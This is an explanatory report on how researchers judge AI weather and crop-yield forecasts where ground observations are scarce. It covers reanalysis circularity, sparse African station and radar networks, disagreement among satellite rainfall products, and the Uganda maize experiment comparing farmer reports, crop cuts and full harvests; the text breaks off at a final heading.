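# Evaluating AI weather and crop forecasts where there are almost no observations to check them

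## AI weather and crop forecasts in places with few observations

In an AI weather forecast, a machine-learning model predicts rain, temperature or wind from patterns in past weather, rather than by solving the equations of atmospheric physics. An AI crop forecast uses a similar method to estimate the harvest of a field or district from satellite images, weather records and soil data. AI weather models have spread quickly since 2022, and much of the new money for them goes to poorer countries. Many of those countries have few weather stations and hardly any fields where anyone has weighed the harvest.

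Forecasts are hard to judge in places with few observations. To score one, an evaluator needs the ground truth, meaning the actual value of what the model forecast, such as how much rain fell or how much grain was harvested. Where nobody measured it, the evaluator has to use a substitute, and how good the forecast looks then depends partly on that substitute.

### How an AI weather model works

An AI weather model starts from a description of the atmosphere at one moment, which gives the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at every point of a global grid and at many heights. GraphCast, a widely used model from Google DeepMind, takes two such descriptions, six hours apart, and computes the state six hours later. It then uses that result as its newest input to compute the next six hours, and forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast and its immediate successors use a grid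 of about 25 km. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) calls this too coarse for the deep storm systems that bring much of Africa's rain. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest model, which forecasts surface variables on a grid of a tenth of a degree, or roughly 11 km at the equator.

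The model learns a working rule for getting from one weather state to the next by training on decades of past weather, without anyone writing the rule. In training, it receives a past state and predicts the one that followed. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers (about 37 million in GraphCast) to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual states.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather, made by feeding old observations into a conventional physical forecasting model that fills the gaps between them. GraphCast trained on the years 1979 to 2017, and WeatherNext 3's training data go back to 1959. Plentiful balloon and station observations keep the reconstruction close to what happened. Where observations are sparse, it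 relies more on the physical model, and the AI model learns the resulting estimates as though they were the actual weather. ERA5 has known biases in African rainfall, which Nath and colleagues attribute to inadequate observational coverage. Sparse observations also affect the AI model each time it runs, because its starting state comes from a similar blend of observations and physical modelling.

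The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the starting state can lead to a quite different forecast a week later. Forecasters therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread is meant to show the uncertainty. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 forecasts, each 15 days long, by injecting random noise into the model. If 48 of the 64 show rain over Kisumu on Thursday, the forecast chance of rain is 75%.

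Marcou (2026) notes in *The rains are coming* that only the wealthiest countries can afford to run ensembles of physical models. Training an AI model also takes a great deal of computation, but running a trained one does not. A reliable forecast used to require a supercomputer costing around $100 million, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026), while a trained AI model produces a ten-day forecast in minutes on one chip.

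### How a crop model arrives at a yield

A crop model usually processes a whole season of data at once. Satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-2 photograph the same field every few days in several bands of light. Living leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so the contrast between the two bands, known as a vegetation index, tracks how dense and green the crop is. The model receives the season's series of index values, along with rainfall, temperature and soil properties, and produces a single yield estimate in tonnes per hectare.

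To learn how its inputs relate to yield, a model needs labels, which are recorded outcomes matched to particular inputs, such as 1.4 tonnes per hectare for one field in one season. Early yield models were linear regressions on rain and temperature. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), a study of Sierra Leone, describes how researchers moved on to methods that combine many decision trees, and to neural networks that take satellite data directly as input. It favours the tree methods for small farms in sub-Saharan Africa because the data there are mostly short runs of official statistics.

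Crop modellers have nothing quite like the ERA5 reanalysis to learn from. ERA5 has a value for every point on the globe, though some may be unreliable, whereas yield labels exist only where somebody measured a harvest. The review *Sentinel-2 for Crop Yield Estimation* (2026) reports that models often explain more than 70 to 80% of the variation in yield when researchers check them against data from combine harvesters. This is a good result for farms that use combines, but weak evidence that the models work on half a hectare of maize that a family cuts by hand. To measure yield on such plots, the review lists farmer surveys, which can be biased, and crop cuts (harvesting and weighing a measured part of a field), which are precise but too laborious to do in large numbers.

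### Stations and radars

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, asks for hourly reports from one surface station every 200 km (WMO, *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations*, 2023). According to the magazine Eos (2025), Africa's average station density is an eighth of what the WMO recommends, and Germany has more reporting surface stations than all of Africa.

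The newest figures cover the world's least developed countries and small island states rather than Africa alone. They come from the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund that pays for stations. These countries have 9% of the surface stations they need reporting to the agreed standard, and 13% of the upper-air stations, which send up balloons. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report.

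Weather radar, which detects rain between stations, is even scarcer. DW's *The race to fix Africa's poor weather forecasting* cites a WMO count of 37 radars in Africa and 345 in Europe and Russia. The technology outlet iAfrikan compares the same 37 with more than 600 in the United States and the European Union. The African number may be out of date, since Tanzania alone installed five radars in 2024, but a few new ones would hardly change the comparison.

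Africa once had over three times as many weather stations as it does now, according to Eos. Uganda had about 500 in the 1960s and fewer than 100 by 2001. Ghana had 518 rainfall stations in the 1970s and now has fewer than 100, iAfrikan reports. Angola had more than 150 stations before independence in 1975 and 20 in 2022, according to DW. Some of the losses were due to war. In Rwanda, the number of reporting stations fell from over 50 to under 10 during and after the 1994 genocide and took nearly 15 years to recover. More were due to a lack of money, as African governments could not replace ageing equipment during the economic depression of the late 1980s and 1990s. Floods in 2000 also destroyed most of Mozambique's stations. Running costs are still a problem. Ghana's weather agency took in 77 million cedis and still had a negative operating cash flow, according to The New Statesman's *Ghana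 must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026).

Weather station networks are slowly growing again. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, a non-profit that builds low-cost stations, has put up more than 750 in 23 countries, and by April 2026 SOFF was paying for equipment and staff in 23 countries, not all of them African. But new stations lack the long records that help in making and evaluating forecasts. A useful forecast has to beat climatology, which gives only the usual weather for the place and season. If it rained on 10 October in 12 of the past 30 years, climatology gives a 40% chance of rain every 10 October. Scientists generally want at least 30 years of observations to establish that baseline, as a climate data scientist explains in allAfrica's *Delayed Rains Hit Farmers As Scientists Turn to AI for Better Forecasts* (2026). Without them, evaluators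 at a new station can't be sure what score a model has to beat.

### Who relies on the forecasts

The largest deployment so far is in India. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent farmers text messages forecasting when the monsoon would start in their area, up to four weeks ahead. The messages went to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, by the government's count in a Press Information Bureau document. Between 31 and 52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation in response. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own system, which issues probabilistic monsoon forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory, as Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

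Forecasts for India are easier to check than forecasts for places with few observations, though, because India has a long rainfall record. According to the University of Chicago, whose researchers led the choice of model for 2025, the team tested seven models on nearly 60 monsoon seasons. It then blended the two best, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall statistics. Each model was overconfident about its onset dates, Marcou writes, so the team used the historical record to correct this. The raw models were not well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often the events happened. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 different days, it rains on about 35 of them. Without a record of what happened on those days, it is hard to tell an overconfident model from a calibrated one.

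The next programmes extend to countries with much thinner records. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced a $60 million portfolio for six organisations, including the University of Chicago and the non-profit Precision Development, which both worked on the Indian messages. They aim to reach 100 million smallholders in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years. The first forecasts will cover the start and end of the monsoon, rain at harvest, rainfall over the coming days and extreme heat, and one of the six will improve its forecasts of wheat disease. Farmers will be able to use chatbots to report what happened on their land and whether the forecast was right. These reports would give evaluators labels from places that have none, though what people report from memory is uncertain.

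Scoones (2026) criticises the announcement in *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?*, objecting that AI models process the same data as before in new ways, and that earlier technical optimists also promised farmers better prediction. He is right about the data, at least where the models learn from reanalysis. The forecasts could still be better than the old ones, but only measurement can show whether they are.

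National weather services are the other main users. Nath and colleagues write that many African centres lack the computers to run a physical model at fine enough resolution or far enough ahead. An AI model removes that obstacle but not the need for observations. Ousmane Ndiaye, head of the African Centre of Meteorological Applications for Development, made the point at a training school in Kigali in October 2026: "We are not doing divination." That autumn, rain that some Rwandan farmers had expected in early September came in mid-October, and maize they had already planted struggled to germinate. A household that misjudges the start of the rains loses its seed and sometimes the season's crop.

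### What the evaluator is missing

Suppose people use a forecast at N combinations of place and date. Write fᵢ for the forecast at one of them, yᵢ for the ground truth there, and S for a score that measures how far apart the two are. The evaluator wants the average score over all the uses:

R = (1/N) Σ S(fᵢ, yᵢ)

The forecasts are all on file. The trouble lies with the yᵢ, and it takes three forms that call for different remedies.

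Sometimes nobody recorded the outcome. In 2023, floods around Lake Kivu, on the border between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, killed at least 595 people, and the research group World Weather Attribution tried to work out how much climate change had contributed. It could not find enough data on how much rain had fallen, when, and where, its co-founder writes in African Arguments' *Without warning*. Anyone who wanted to score a rainfall forecast for those days would lack the same data. Statistical methods cannot compute a term of the sum whose outcome yᵢ is missing, so they have to estimate it from other data, which requires an assumption.

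Often a record exists but contains errors, so the evaluator has only zᵢ = yᵢ + eᵢ, where yᵢ is the true value and eᵢ is an unknown error. DW reports that volunteers and other non-professionals in West Africa still collect more than 60% of weather data by hand, and that the quality suffers. Satellite estimates of rainfall disagree so much that Nath and colleagues score every model against three of them rather than treat any one as the truth. Such errors can make a good forecast score badly. If 20 mm of rain fell and the model forecast 20 mm, but a blocked gauge recorded nothing, the correct forecast receives a large penalty. Errors can also make a bad forecast score well, when the model and the reference data (whatever the evaluator uses in place of the ground truth) are wrong in the same direction.

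Sometimes the records are accurate but come from places that don't represent the whole region. African stations cluster along roads and in cities, according to Eos, while the farmers are elsewhere. In a hypothetical region of 100 grid cells, only ten have stations, all in the lowlands. If the average forecast error is 2 mm in those ten cells and 6 mm in the other 90, the evaluator reports 2 mm, but the average across the region is 5.6 mm. More years of readings from the same ten stations would make the evaluator more confident in the 2 mm figure without correcting it.

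Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 to predict temperature and humidity at individual stations, using roughly 5,000 at airports and 15,000 in denser networks, mainly in Europe and North America, along with ships and buoys. They held out a random 5% of the land stations for testing. The model showed strong biases in regions with few observations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce them, the team added 2,000 synthetic stations an hour at random locations, with readings interpolated from ERA5 or ECMWF's more recent analyses. They report that the biases shrank greatly and that scores at the held-out stations got no worse. Those scores alone would have revealed little about the biases or the improvement, because the held-out stations are in the same well-observed places as the training stations. The added stations also tie the model more closely to the reanalysis in the regions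 where the reanalysis has the fewest observations to draw on.

The Andes problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The inputs may differ, as with a mountain valley unlike any in the training set. The relationship between inputs and outcomes may also differ. For example, a fertilised field can produce three tonnes of grain and a poor one only one tonne, even though both look equally green from space. Some researchers create the shift deliberately to measure how much it reduces accuracy. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) tests yield models on African countries left out of their training.

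Data that cover more places tend to be less accurate. Satellite rainfall estimates cover areas with no ground observations, but they have larger errors. Crop cuts have small errors but are slow and expensive, so they cover few fields.

A related difficulty arises in supervising AI systems generally, when the supervisor cannot directly judge whether the output is right. Work on methods for handling this is called scalable oversight. For instance, a manager who cannot program may have to decide whether to run ten thousand lines of code that an AI system wrote, and may ask a second AI system to look for faults. Rainfall and harvests are convenient for studying these methods because a right answer exists even when nobody has recorded it, and somebody can install a gauge, at some cost, to measure next season's rainfall.

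## Reanalysis, satellites and stations as substitutes for the truth

Evaluators without ground truth usually use a reanalysis, a satellite estimate or data from whatever stations exist. Each has errors, and a forecast can look good when checked against one and worse than having no forecast when checked against another.

### Where the reference data come from

To produce ERA5, ECMWF's physical model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, and a statistical procedure called data assimilation then adjusts the prediction towards the observations from those hours. The corrected state becomes the starting point for the next short forecast. More than ten million observations enter ERA5 every day (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, *MAUSAM*, 2025), but its rainfall estimates are weak even in well-observed countries. ECMWF feeds no rainfall measurements from India into ERA5, so the physical model calculates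 the rain there from temperature, humidity and wind.

Forecasting centres run the same procedure in real time to get a starting state, called an analysis, for each new forecast. An analysis uses slightly fewer observations than a reanalysis because the centre cannot wait long for late ones before issuing its forecast.

Satellites measure radiation, and an algorithm estimates rainfall from it. Infrared sensors observe the same area continuously and record how cold the cloud tops are. Very cold tops usually belong to tall storm clouds, but low clouds can also produce rain and high, thin ones may not. Microwave sensors respond to the water and ice inside the cloud, which are more directly related to rainfall, but their satellites pass over a given place only intermittently.

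Nath and colleagues use three rainfall products that combine these signals in different ways. IMERG, from the American and Japanese space agencies, carries microwave estimates forward between satellite passes, fills gaps with infrared data, and adjusts the result to monthly totals that include rain gauge data. RFEv2, which the US weather agency NOAA developed for famine early warning in Africa, merges infrared, microwave and daily gauge data. CHIRPS, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, starts from a map of the usual rainfall for each month, scales it with infrared data, and blends in station readings. All three rely on gauges for correction, so they tend to be least reliable in the same places, where few gauges report.

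Weather stations measure rain directly, but wind and splashing make their gauges collect too little. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, three AI models forecast slightly more monsoon rain than India's gauges recorded. The researchers think the gauges are more likely to be wrong than the models, which would mean the forecasts were closer to the true rainfall than the data used to check them.

Evaluators can also introduce errors into good reference data while preparing them. Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts*, compared four monsoon seasons of GraphCast forecasts with IMERG. In an earlier version of their analysis, GraphCast appeared to forecast about 5 mm a day too much rain over central India, because converting IMERG to GraphCast's grid had roughly halved the observed rainfall. After they corrected the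 conversion, the forecasts were slightly too dry, by 0.7 to 1.2 mm a day. Such an error is fairly easy to notice in India because so many people have measured the monsoon there. The same error over the Congo Basin, where there are few measurements, might have been published.

### Scoring a model on its own training data

Write f for a forecast, y for the true value and r for ERA5's value at the same place and time. The forecast's error then splits into two parts:

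f − y = (f − r) + (r − y)

A score against ERA5 measures only f − r, the difference between the forecast and ERA5. It leaves out r − y, ERA5's own error, much of which a model trained on ERA5 has learned to reproduce. Suppose ERA5 is 2°C too cool in some valley every afternoon. On an afternoon when the thermometer reaches 30°C, ERA5 shows 28°C. An AI model that forecasts 28°C gets a perfect score, while a rival that correctly forecasts 30°C gets a 2°C error.

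This circularity does little harm where observations are dense, because r − y is small there. Where few observations entered ERA5, r is mostly the physical model's output, so a good score mainly shows that the AI model imitates the physical model well. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) point out in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* that ERA5 has a dry bias even in the United States. An AI model can inherit such a bias, and a test against ERA5 wouldn't reveal it.

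Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023) made an early attempt to measure the problem in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*. They trained a version of FourCastNet, an AI model originally from Nvidia, and compared it, ECMWF's physical model and ERA5 itself with a year of station readings from around the world. For most variables and regions the three had nearly identical errors, although AI models of the time were already beating the physical model in tests against ERA5. FourCastNet's errors closely followed ERA5's, which for temperature were largest in West and East Asia, South America and southern Africa. AI models have improved a great deal since, but one that learns only from ERA5 is still unlikely to correct such errors.

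Switching to a different gridded dataset does not necessarily provide a neutral reference. Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physical model in four regions over four separate months. They used ECMWF's operational analysis as ground truth, to avoid testing GraphCast on its training data, though both models' forecasts also start from that analysis. But the version of GraphCast they tested had extra training on the analysis. They mention this when describing the model, yet in their list of limitations they treat the analysis as external to its training. The analysis is also produced by the physical model's forecasting cycle, which they acknowledge favours the physical model by an amount they cannot determine. The reference therefore favours both models, each to an unknown degree.

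GraphCast had smaller errors than the physical model in March, October and January, in all four regions and for all three upper-air variables. In July, over southern Brazil, its five-day forecasts of the pressure pattern 5.5 km up had errors 52% larger than the physical model's. The advantage the physical model gets from being scored against ECMWF's analysis is unlikely to explain so large a gap on its own, because the same analysis was used in the other three months. Rowell and Kupssinskü suspect that GraphCast's six-hour steps are too long for fast-moving winter storms. A test on the individual July forecasts was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so this single winter month doesn't settle whether GraphCast does worse in winter. Over the Amazon, GraphCast's forecasts were usually closer than the physical model's to ECMWF's estimate of the weather, but nobody checked that estimate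 against balloons or stations, so the result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### Seven models against Indian stations

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. They ran seven AI models over India for 2022: FourCastNet and its successor, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google's GraphCast and GenCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. They computed the average error in surface temperature and wind separately against ERA5 and 458 India Meteorological Department stations. The errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead.

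The models most closely matched the data they had trained on, which for most of them was ERA5. Aurora, which Microsoft trained on the output of many weather and climate models, most closely matched ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. So did GraphCast beyond the first day, after extra training on five years of those forecasts. Rainfall showed the same pattern in the western state of Maharashtra, where GraphCast's and AIFS's predictions correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges, although no Indian rain measurements had gone into ERA5.

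Some of the 15 to 45%, though, comes from comparing a point with an area, rather than from forecasts being worse than they looked. A grid cell 25 km across covers more than 600 square kilometres, while a rain gauge is about as wide as a dinner plate. Suppose a storm drops 40 mm on a quarter of the cell and leaves the rest dry. The cell average is 10 mm, which is what a perfect model would forecast. That forecast looks 30 mm too low against a gauge under the storm and 10 mm too high against a gauge anywhere else. For a gauge placed at random, the expected error is 15 mm, even though the forecast for the cell was correct. The problem is milder for temperature. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so a station 300 m above the average height of its cell will read about 2°C colder than a correct forecast for the cell.

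The gap therefore mixes ERA5's errors, the stations' errors and the mismatch between point and cell, and Gupta and colleagues do not separate them. Their 15-day result does put a minimum on the difference between ERA5 and the stations. A forecast's average error against the stations cannot exceed its average error against ERA5 plus the average difference between ERA5 and the stations. If the error against the stations is double the error against ERA5, then ERA5 must differ from the stations by at least as much as a 15-day forecast differs from ERA5. That is a large difference, and it does not depend on how good the forecasts are. But it doesn't fully explain the gap. If the difference were fixed and unrelated to the forecast errors, it should matter less in relative terms as those errors grow with lead time, and here the relative gap widened. The factor of two is a good reason to distrust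 scores against ERA5, but it doesn't reliably show how bad the forecasts are.

Scoring ERA5 itself against the stations, as Ramavajjala and Mitra did, shows how much of the error was already in the training data. To separate ERA5's mistakes from the mismatch between a station and its grid cell, an evaluator needs several stations in one cell, so that their average comes close to the cell's true value. Networks that dense are rare where the question matters most.

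Evaluators can partly correct for the mismatch between gridded forecasts and stations. Rasp and colleagues interpolate each forecast to the station's exact position and correct coarse temperature forecasts for the difference in height. For rain, Loveday and Hertneky take every forecast value in a square around the station and treat them as equally likely outcomes. They do this partly because of the double penalty. A detailed model that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, for rain that didn't fall where it was forecast and for rain that fell where it wasn't, while a coarse model that shows no storm is penalized only once. Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with an American physical model with a 3 km grid, at US stations over 32 months. Which model ranked higher depended on the size of the square, which the evaluator chooses. With squares of nearly equal size,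 the 3 km model predicted extreme rain better only at short lead times.

### GraphCast at African stations

A team led by Ciira wa Maina at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya ran GraphCast for Africa and compared its forecasts with readings from more than 100 stations across the continent. Russo (2026), in an article for the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted the work, reports that rainfall and temperature errors were about twice those typical of Europe. Maina attributes this to ERA5 not always capturing local African weather patterns, and says models need further training on regional data.

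He may well be right, but a ratio of raw errors cannot show it, because it also reflects how variable the weather is. Imagine that climatology misses daily rainfall by 2 mm on average in one region and by 6 mm in another. A model with errors of 1.5 mm in the first and 3 mm in the second has twice the error in the second region. Yet it removes half of climatology's error there and only a quarter in the first. Much of Africa's rain falls in short, heavy, local storms, so forecasts of its amount would have larger errors than in Europe even if the model were equally skilful in both. The usual correction is a skill score:

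skill = 1 − (model's error / climatology's error)

In the example this gives 0.25 for the first region and 0.5 for the second.

The temperature result is the more worrying of the two, because the correction probably makes GraphCast look worse. Day-to-day temperatures vary less in the tropics than in Europe, so climatology is harder to beat there, and an error twice the European size may mean very little skill. Some of that error could still come from stations that sit higher or lower than their grid cells.

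A low rainfall error can be as misleading as a high one. Ramavajjala and Mitra used root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count heavily. On North American rainfall, FourCastNet scored better than ERA5, the data it had learned from. A forecast of no rain anywhere on any day scored better still. Most places are dry most of the time, and a model that forecasts too little rain avoids the large errors that come from putting a downpour in the wrong place.

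### The same forecasts against three rainfall products

Nath and colleagues designed their African comparison to address both difficulties. They measured skill relative to climatology and used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole range of outcomes a forecast allows with the one that occurred. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

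They compared GraphCast, which gives a single forecast, and two later Google models, GenCast and FGN, which give ensembles, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. The forecasts covered 2020 to 2025, though not every model had every year, and ran from one to nine days ahead. They first recalibrated all the models by isotonic regression so that differences in forecast confidence would not decide the result. They then scored the models separately against IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS, computing climatology from each product. A grid cell counted as wet in a given month if its usual rainfall was at least 1 mm a day that month, and as dry otherwise.

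| Reference | All areas | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models beat the physical model | AI models ahead by about 0.007 mm per hour | Models hardly differ |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI models ahead by about 0.0035 mm per hour | Models hardly differ |
| CHIRPS | All but GraphCast worse than climatology | AI models ahead by about 0.0035 mm per hour | All worse than climatology, GraphCast by the least |

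An evaluator who used only one of these products could have reported that AI models are better than the physical model in Africa, that they are no different, or that most of them are worse than having no forecast. The disagreement comes mainly from the dry areas, and Nath and colleagues trace it to how CHIRPS works. CHIRPS scales a map of usual rainfall up or down, so it shows zero wherever the usual rainfall is zero, even if rain fell that day. Climatology also predicts zero there, so it gets a perfect score against CHIRPS. A model that predicts a little drizzle scores worse, even on a day when drizzle falls.

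GraphCast lost by the least, about 0.001 mm per hour, compared with 0.015 to 0.02 for the others. Nath and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give one forecast predicts "no rain" more readily, while an ensemble gives a range of outcomes. GraphCast's better score may therefore reflect a closer match to a quirk of CHIRPS. The others' losses are several times larger than the AI models' lead over the physical model in wet areas, so these losses dominate the average for the continent.

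The models may be partly responsible, because both physical and AI models tend to produce too much very light rain, which would lower their scores in dry areas against any reference. However, the models hardly differ in those areas when scored against IMERG and RFEv2, which suggests that the problem lies with CHIRPS. Station readings from the dry areas would be needed to confirm this.

In wet areas, the AI models score better against all three products. Their lead is half as large on RFEv2 and CHIRPS as on IMERG, but so is the physical model's lead over climatology, so these two products may limit how far any forecast can beat climatology. The agreement is good evidence, but weaker than three independent confirmations, because all three products use infrared images and gauges and can therefore share errors. Statistical methods that estimate errors by comparing sources assume that the sources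 do not share them.

Even in wet areas, the choice of rainfall product can change how far ahead a forecast appears useful. From June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, the physical model no longer beat climatology beyond five to seven days. The AI models stopped beating it at about seven days when scored against RFEv2 or CHIRPS, but still beat it past that point when scored against IMERG. A weather service deciding whether to publish a nine-day rain forecast would therefore reach a different decision depending on which product it used.

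The team also mapped where GraphCast and FGN improved on the physical model, using only 2024 and 2025, which were largely outside the models' training data. The median gain was about 5% on all three products, except for some of the longer forecasts scored on CHIRPS. Around Cameroon and Gabon, it exceeded 15% one day ahead in the June to September season, then fell to 2–5% at longer range. In the Congo Basin, it stayed at 3–5%.

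The 5% is the median over only those grid cells where the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level. Those made up more than half the cells in most cases with IMERG, but at most about a quarter with CHIRPS. Leaving out cells with small or uncertain differences makes the typical gain look larger, but it would not by itself make the gains outnumber the losses, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

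Developers also keep extending the training data towards the present, which leaves fewer unseen years for testing. Nath and colleagues therefore suggest scoring forecasts in real time, because no model can have trained on weather that has not happened yet.

### When the stations become training data

Google's WeatherNext 3 partly avoids the circularity by learning from stations as well as from analyses. Rasp and colleagues report that, at short lead times and at stations left out of training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than that of Google's previous model and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble. The part of the model that predicts station readings takes the location's elevation as an input, so some of the gain probably comes from removing the mismatch between point and cell, and some from correcting errors in the analysis.

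Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 on IMERG and on Google's own rainfall estimate. The version of its forecast based on Google's estimate improved on earlier models by up to 60% when scored against IMERG, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Scoring the model against data it was trained on does not account for all of the drop from 60% to 10%. Comparing a gauge at one point with a forecast for a whole grid cell adds the same error to every model's score, which shrinks percentage differences. But IMERG is no longer an independent check on this model, as Rasp and colleagues acknowledge, so Nath and colleagues' comparison would be harder to interpret if they repeated it with WeatherNext 3.

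Stations could have the same problem. A model that trains on a station can learn its peculiarities, such as a sensor that reads high or a runway that stays warm after sunset, and will then score better there than in a village 20 km away. The held-out stations guard against this, and the published temperature comparison uses only the held-out airport stations, about 250 worldwide. Errors at held-out stations were only a few percent larger than at the training stations. That is reassuring for places with stations nearby, but a typical held-out station has several training stations around it, so the model can largely fill in its temperature from theirs.

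The data cleaning also weakens the training where ERA5 is poor. The team removed any training reading that differed from ERA5 by more than 5°C. This removes faulty readings from broken sensors, but it also removes correct readings from places where ERA5 is badly wrong, which are the readings the model had most to learn from. The team did not apply the filter to the test stations, so the scores do include those places if they have a station.

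To estimate accuracy where there are no stations, an evaluator should hold out whole regions. Google could train the station component without readings from Kenya, Uganda or Tanzania, then score it at the stations there. The synthetic stations filled in from the reanalysis could stay, since a place without real stations would have those too. Excluding stations in a buffer zone around the region would stop the model from using those just across the border. Repeating this for other regions would show how much accuracy falls when the nearest training station is hundreds of kilometres away. This need not take much compute, because Google trains the station component in separate stages with the rest of the model frozen, so only that component would need retraining each time.

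Even then, readings from the held-out stations may have reached the model through the analysis that starts each forecast, and only ECMWF could remove them from that analysis. The result also applies to another region only if the two regions have similar terrain and weather, so a test against Kenyan stations may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in the Congo Basin.

Holding out stations for testing also leaves fewer to improve the forecast, which matters in a country with only 20. One compromise is to hold out a region for the evaluation and then train the released model on all the data, although the published score then belongs to a slightly different model. Another is to test on newly installed stations. Their readings cannot have been in the training data, so the first season gives a clean test of any model finished before the stations were installed. This works only if the developers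 agree not to train on the readings until someone has scored the forecasts.

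## Crop yields: when the measurements themselves are unreliable

Yield is the weight of a harvest divided by the area it grew on. On small African farms, often nobody has measured either the weight or the area, so the recorded yield can be less accurate than the forecast it is used to check.

### Four ways to measure a yield

The cheapest way to measure a plot's yield is to ask the farmer. An interviewer visits after the harvest, asks how much grain the plot produced, and divides the answer by the plot's area, ideally measured by walking the boundary with a GPS receiver. This adds little to the cost of a household survey. But farmers forget and round off, they may have picked some of the crop early, and many count in local units that someone has to convert into kilograms of dry grain.

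In a crop cut, surveyors mark out part of the field, ask the farmer to leave it alone until harvest, then cut, dry and weigh what grew there instead of relying on the farmer's memory. This takes at least two visits, and the result depends on where the marked area falls, because yields vary a great deal within a field. For the dataset *Maize management and yield of smallholder farmers in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the non-profit One Acre Fund harvested two randomly placed boxes of 36 m² per field but avoided the edges, where crops often grow poorly, so the recorded yields are probably a little high. For 30% of the fields, the dataset gives only a nearby town or the district as the location, which is too vague to match a field with a satellite image.

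Harvesting the whole plot avoids the problem of choosing where to cut, but researchers seldom do it because a team has to arrive when the farmer is ready and then cut, shell and weigh everything.

District statistics are free and can go back decades. *HarvestStat Africa* (Lee, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) compiles them for 33 countries and describes how they can be wrong. In some countries, agencies save time and fuel in bad years by not sending surveyors to areas where the crop failed. The record then shows "not collected" instead of a yield near zero. Officials also sometimes fill a gap with an earlier year's figure, as they did for Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2021/22, after war had broken out there.

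Both practices distort a test of forecasts. Leaving out failed harvests removes the cases when a warning would have mattered most, and copying last year's figure gives a perfect score to a forecast of no change. Lee and colleagues flag suspiciously steady runs of four or more values, but otherwise they often cannot judge a figure's accuracy because no other source exists for that district.

### The Uganda maize experiment

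*Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (Lobell, Azzari and colleagues, 2019) compared farmers' reports, crop cuts, full harvests and satellite estimates in one place and season. The Uganda Bureau of Statistics did the fieldwork in 2016, covering one maize plot from each of 463 households in a 400 km² area of the country's main maize region. The median plot was 0.11 hectares, about the size of four tennis courts.

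On every plot, surveyors marked an 8 m by 8 m square at a random position, and local monitors visited weekly to make sure the farmer treated it like the rest of the plot. The team dried and reweighed the grain from these squares in Kampala. On 211 randomly chosen plots, the team also harvested the rest of the crop. The researchers used farmers' reports only from the other 252 plots, because farmers who had just helped surveyors bag the whole harvest would probably have given more accurate answers than usual.

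| Method | Plots | Mean yield (t/ha) | Median yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's report | 252 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| Crop cut | 463 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Full harvest | 211 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The mean reported yield was 2.7 times the mean from full harvests, but the median was only 1.5 times as high, so a minority of extreme reports accounts for much of the gap between the means. Eleven farmers reported more than 5 t/ha, eight of them on plots smaller than 0.05 hectares. Errors in weight distort yield estimates more on small plots. Overstating the harvest by 50 kg adds 1.25 t/ha on 0.04 hectares, but only 0.125 t/ha on 0.4 hectares.

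An evaluator can't correct for this, because the reports didn't rank the plots correctly. Their correlation with the crop cuts was 0.04, so they explained less than 1% of the variance. Excluding plots under 0.05 hectares raised the correlation to 0.28, but the reports still explained less than 10% of the variance.

The crop cuts gave nearly the right average yield but were unreliable for individual plots. Their correlation with the full harvests was 0.51, so they captured only about a quarter of the variation. The correlation was higher, at 0.70, on plots with only maize. The square covered about 6% of a median plot, and the rest could yield much more or less. Averaging many crop cuts can give a good estimate of a district's yield, but a single crop cut is a weak check on a forecast for one plot.

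### Satellite estimates for the same plots

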